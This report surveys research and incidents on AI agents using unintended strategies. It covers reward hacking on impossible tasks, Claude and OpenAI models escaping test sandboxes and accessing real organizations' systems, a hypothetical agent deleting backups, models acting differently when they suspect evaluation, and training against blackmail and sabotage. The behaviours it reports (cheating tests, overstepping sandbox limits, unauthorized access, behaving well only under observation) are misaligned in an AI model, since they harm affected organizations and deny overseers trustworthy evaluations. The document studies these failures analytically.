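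The researchers then told the models not to use the particular exploit in each test. Cheating fell almost to zero on the sales test but much less on the coding tests. Such an instruction removes any blind spot because it describes the exploit to the model. If the models had been avoiding the exploit mainly because they didn't know about it, cheating should have risen. But the researchers expect such instructions to help less in real use, where nobody can list every exploit.

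These results measure models' willingness to use exploits more than their ability to find them. The researchers chose exploits that require little skill so that they could compare weak and strong models. Inventing a missing summary, for example, doesn't require a model to find a well-hidden strategy.

### Cheats that researchers supplied

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what happens when a model learns to cheat in realistic training. Before that training, they gave the model knowledge of the cheats, which made it more likely to try them. The study therefore can't show whether the model would have found them by itself.

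Anthropic's account of an earlier model suggests that such help isn't always necessary. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that handled only the cases in a test instead of solving the general problem. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic attributed this partly to training that had rewarded the same behavior. The model must have produced the shortcut during training for the reward to reinforce it.

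The effects of rewarding a cheat may matter more than the cheat itself. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite the November study among the evidence that rewarding a model for exploiting flaws can make it misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code or the oversight of AI systems. Rewarding the cloud agent for deleting backups might therefore change how it treats the people who check its work.

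### Agents that left their test environments

Events in 2026 provide stronger evidence that models can find strategies nobody intended. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, which no list of known escape routes would have included. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that the models then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

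*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That is a rate of roughly one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably offered no comparable opportunity, so the rate doesn't measure how often Claude takes such an opportunity when it has one.

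The rate was far higher in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual security safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%.

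*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. By itself, that would be a dangerous misjudgment, like those of the coding agents that accidentally wiped data. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly. A model's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence about whether it failed to recognize a harm or recognized it and went ahead.

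Such behavior seems to be much rarer outside tests of this kind. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, a later version, it found some unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. These were attempts to finish the user's task, with no sign of an independent goal. The cloud agent would delete the backups for a similar reason. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce hundreds of cases over millions of runs.

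### Lower rates in newer models

Some recent models use unintended strategies much less often than their predecessors, so capability alone does not determine how often agents use them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, although the newer model is better at finding software flaws.

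An earlier comparison suggests the same conclusion. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic safety report, gives results for tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45% cheated | 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20% |
| Impossible tasks using a computer's screen | 24% | 13.3% |
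| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

On the screen tasks, the older model cheated more often with the instruction than without it, while the newer one cheated much less. Changes in training can evidently outweigh any increase in cheating that comes from greater skill.

### What a rate of 3% can mean

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is good for users, but it doesn't show what protects them. An agent uses an opening only if it notices it and then chooses to use it, and suspecting that it is being tested can affect that choice. Three hypothetical models would all score 3.1% for different reasons.

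| Model | Rate in the test | After somebody points out the opening | When it doesn't suspect a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the opening 3.1% of the time and always uses it | 3.1% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Always notices it and uses it 3.1% of the time | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Always notices it, suspects a test 90% of the time and then holds back, and otherwise uses it 31% of the time | 3.1% | 3.1% | 31% |

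The first model has a blind spot, which it could lose by searching more or reading one engineer's blog post. The second rejects the option. The third is safe mainly while people are testing it. Testers could try to tell the three apart by pointing out the option, although a real model might take this as permission or as a sign that it is being tested.

Another Anthropic test, reported in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), provides evidence on the first possibility. It gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. A blind spot can't explain the restraint in those cases, because the models had already found the way out. Simple measures, such as describing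 the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%. This is consistent with a model that respects a boundary once it knows where the boundary is, but not with one that stays inside because it can't see the gap.

Suspicion of testing is harder to rule out. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility needn't change what a model does, but in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioral audits, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that such a suspicion had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost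 no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic altered the processing of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that it voiced less suspicion of being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in tempting situations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement in newer models comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

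Written reasoning is becoming less useful for settling such questions with Anthropic's Claude models as well as with OpenAI's Astra. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is therefore working on ways to detect unwritten reasoning directly.

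### How far trained avoidance spreads

Developers can train a model to avoid a harmful option without knowing whether it has learned to overlook it or to reject it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) come close to comparing the two in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could serve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Then they trained copies of the model on different sets of examples.

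| Training examples | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the assistant doesn't take the harmful option | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where it also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

In the second row, the model's rate fell by less than a third, which is surprisingly little after about 10,000 examples of an assistant not acting on a very similar temptation. In the third row's examples, the assistant more often considered the harmful act and explained why it was wrong, whereas in the second row's it might not mention the act at all. The contrast is imperfect, since some of the second row's examples also named the dilemma. Still, examples that explained why to reject the option worked much better than examples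 in which the assistant just did something else.

The advice examples in the last row generalized furthest. In these, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, so they are quite unlike the test. They used about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of examples resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the reasoning was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehavior rose to 19%.

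Training a model on cases that resemble a test can make it look safer than it is. This training lowered the rate of misbehavior on the test without a matching improvement in the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

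After the advice training, the model still considered blackmail. In one sample answer, it lists blackmail as its first option, works out how the threat would succeed, and rejects it as manipulative and unethical. An agent trained this way on backups would still know how much it could save by deleting them.

Other evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But people had already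 described and measured all ten failures, and developers can't do that for a strategy nobody has thought of.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. If the cloud agent trains in a simulator that rewards every dollar saved and where disks never fail, those rewards will work against whatever it has learned about why companies keep backups.
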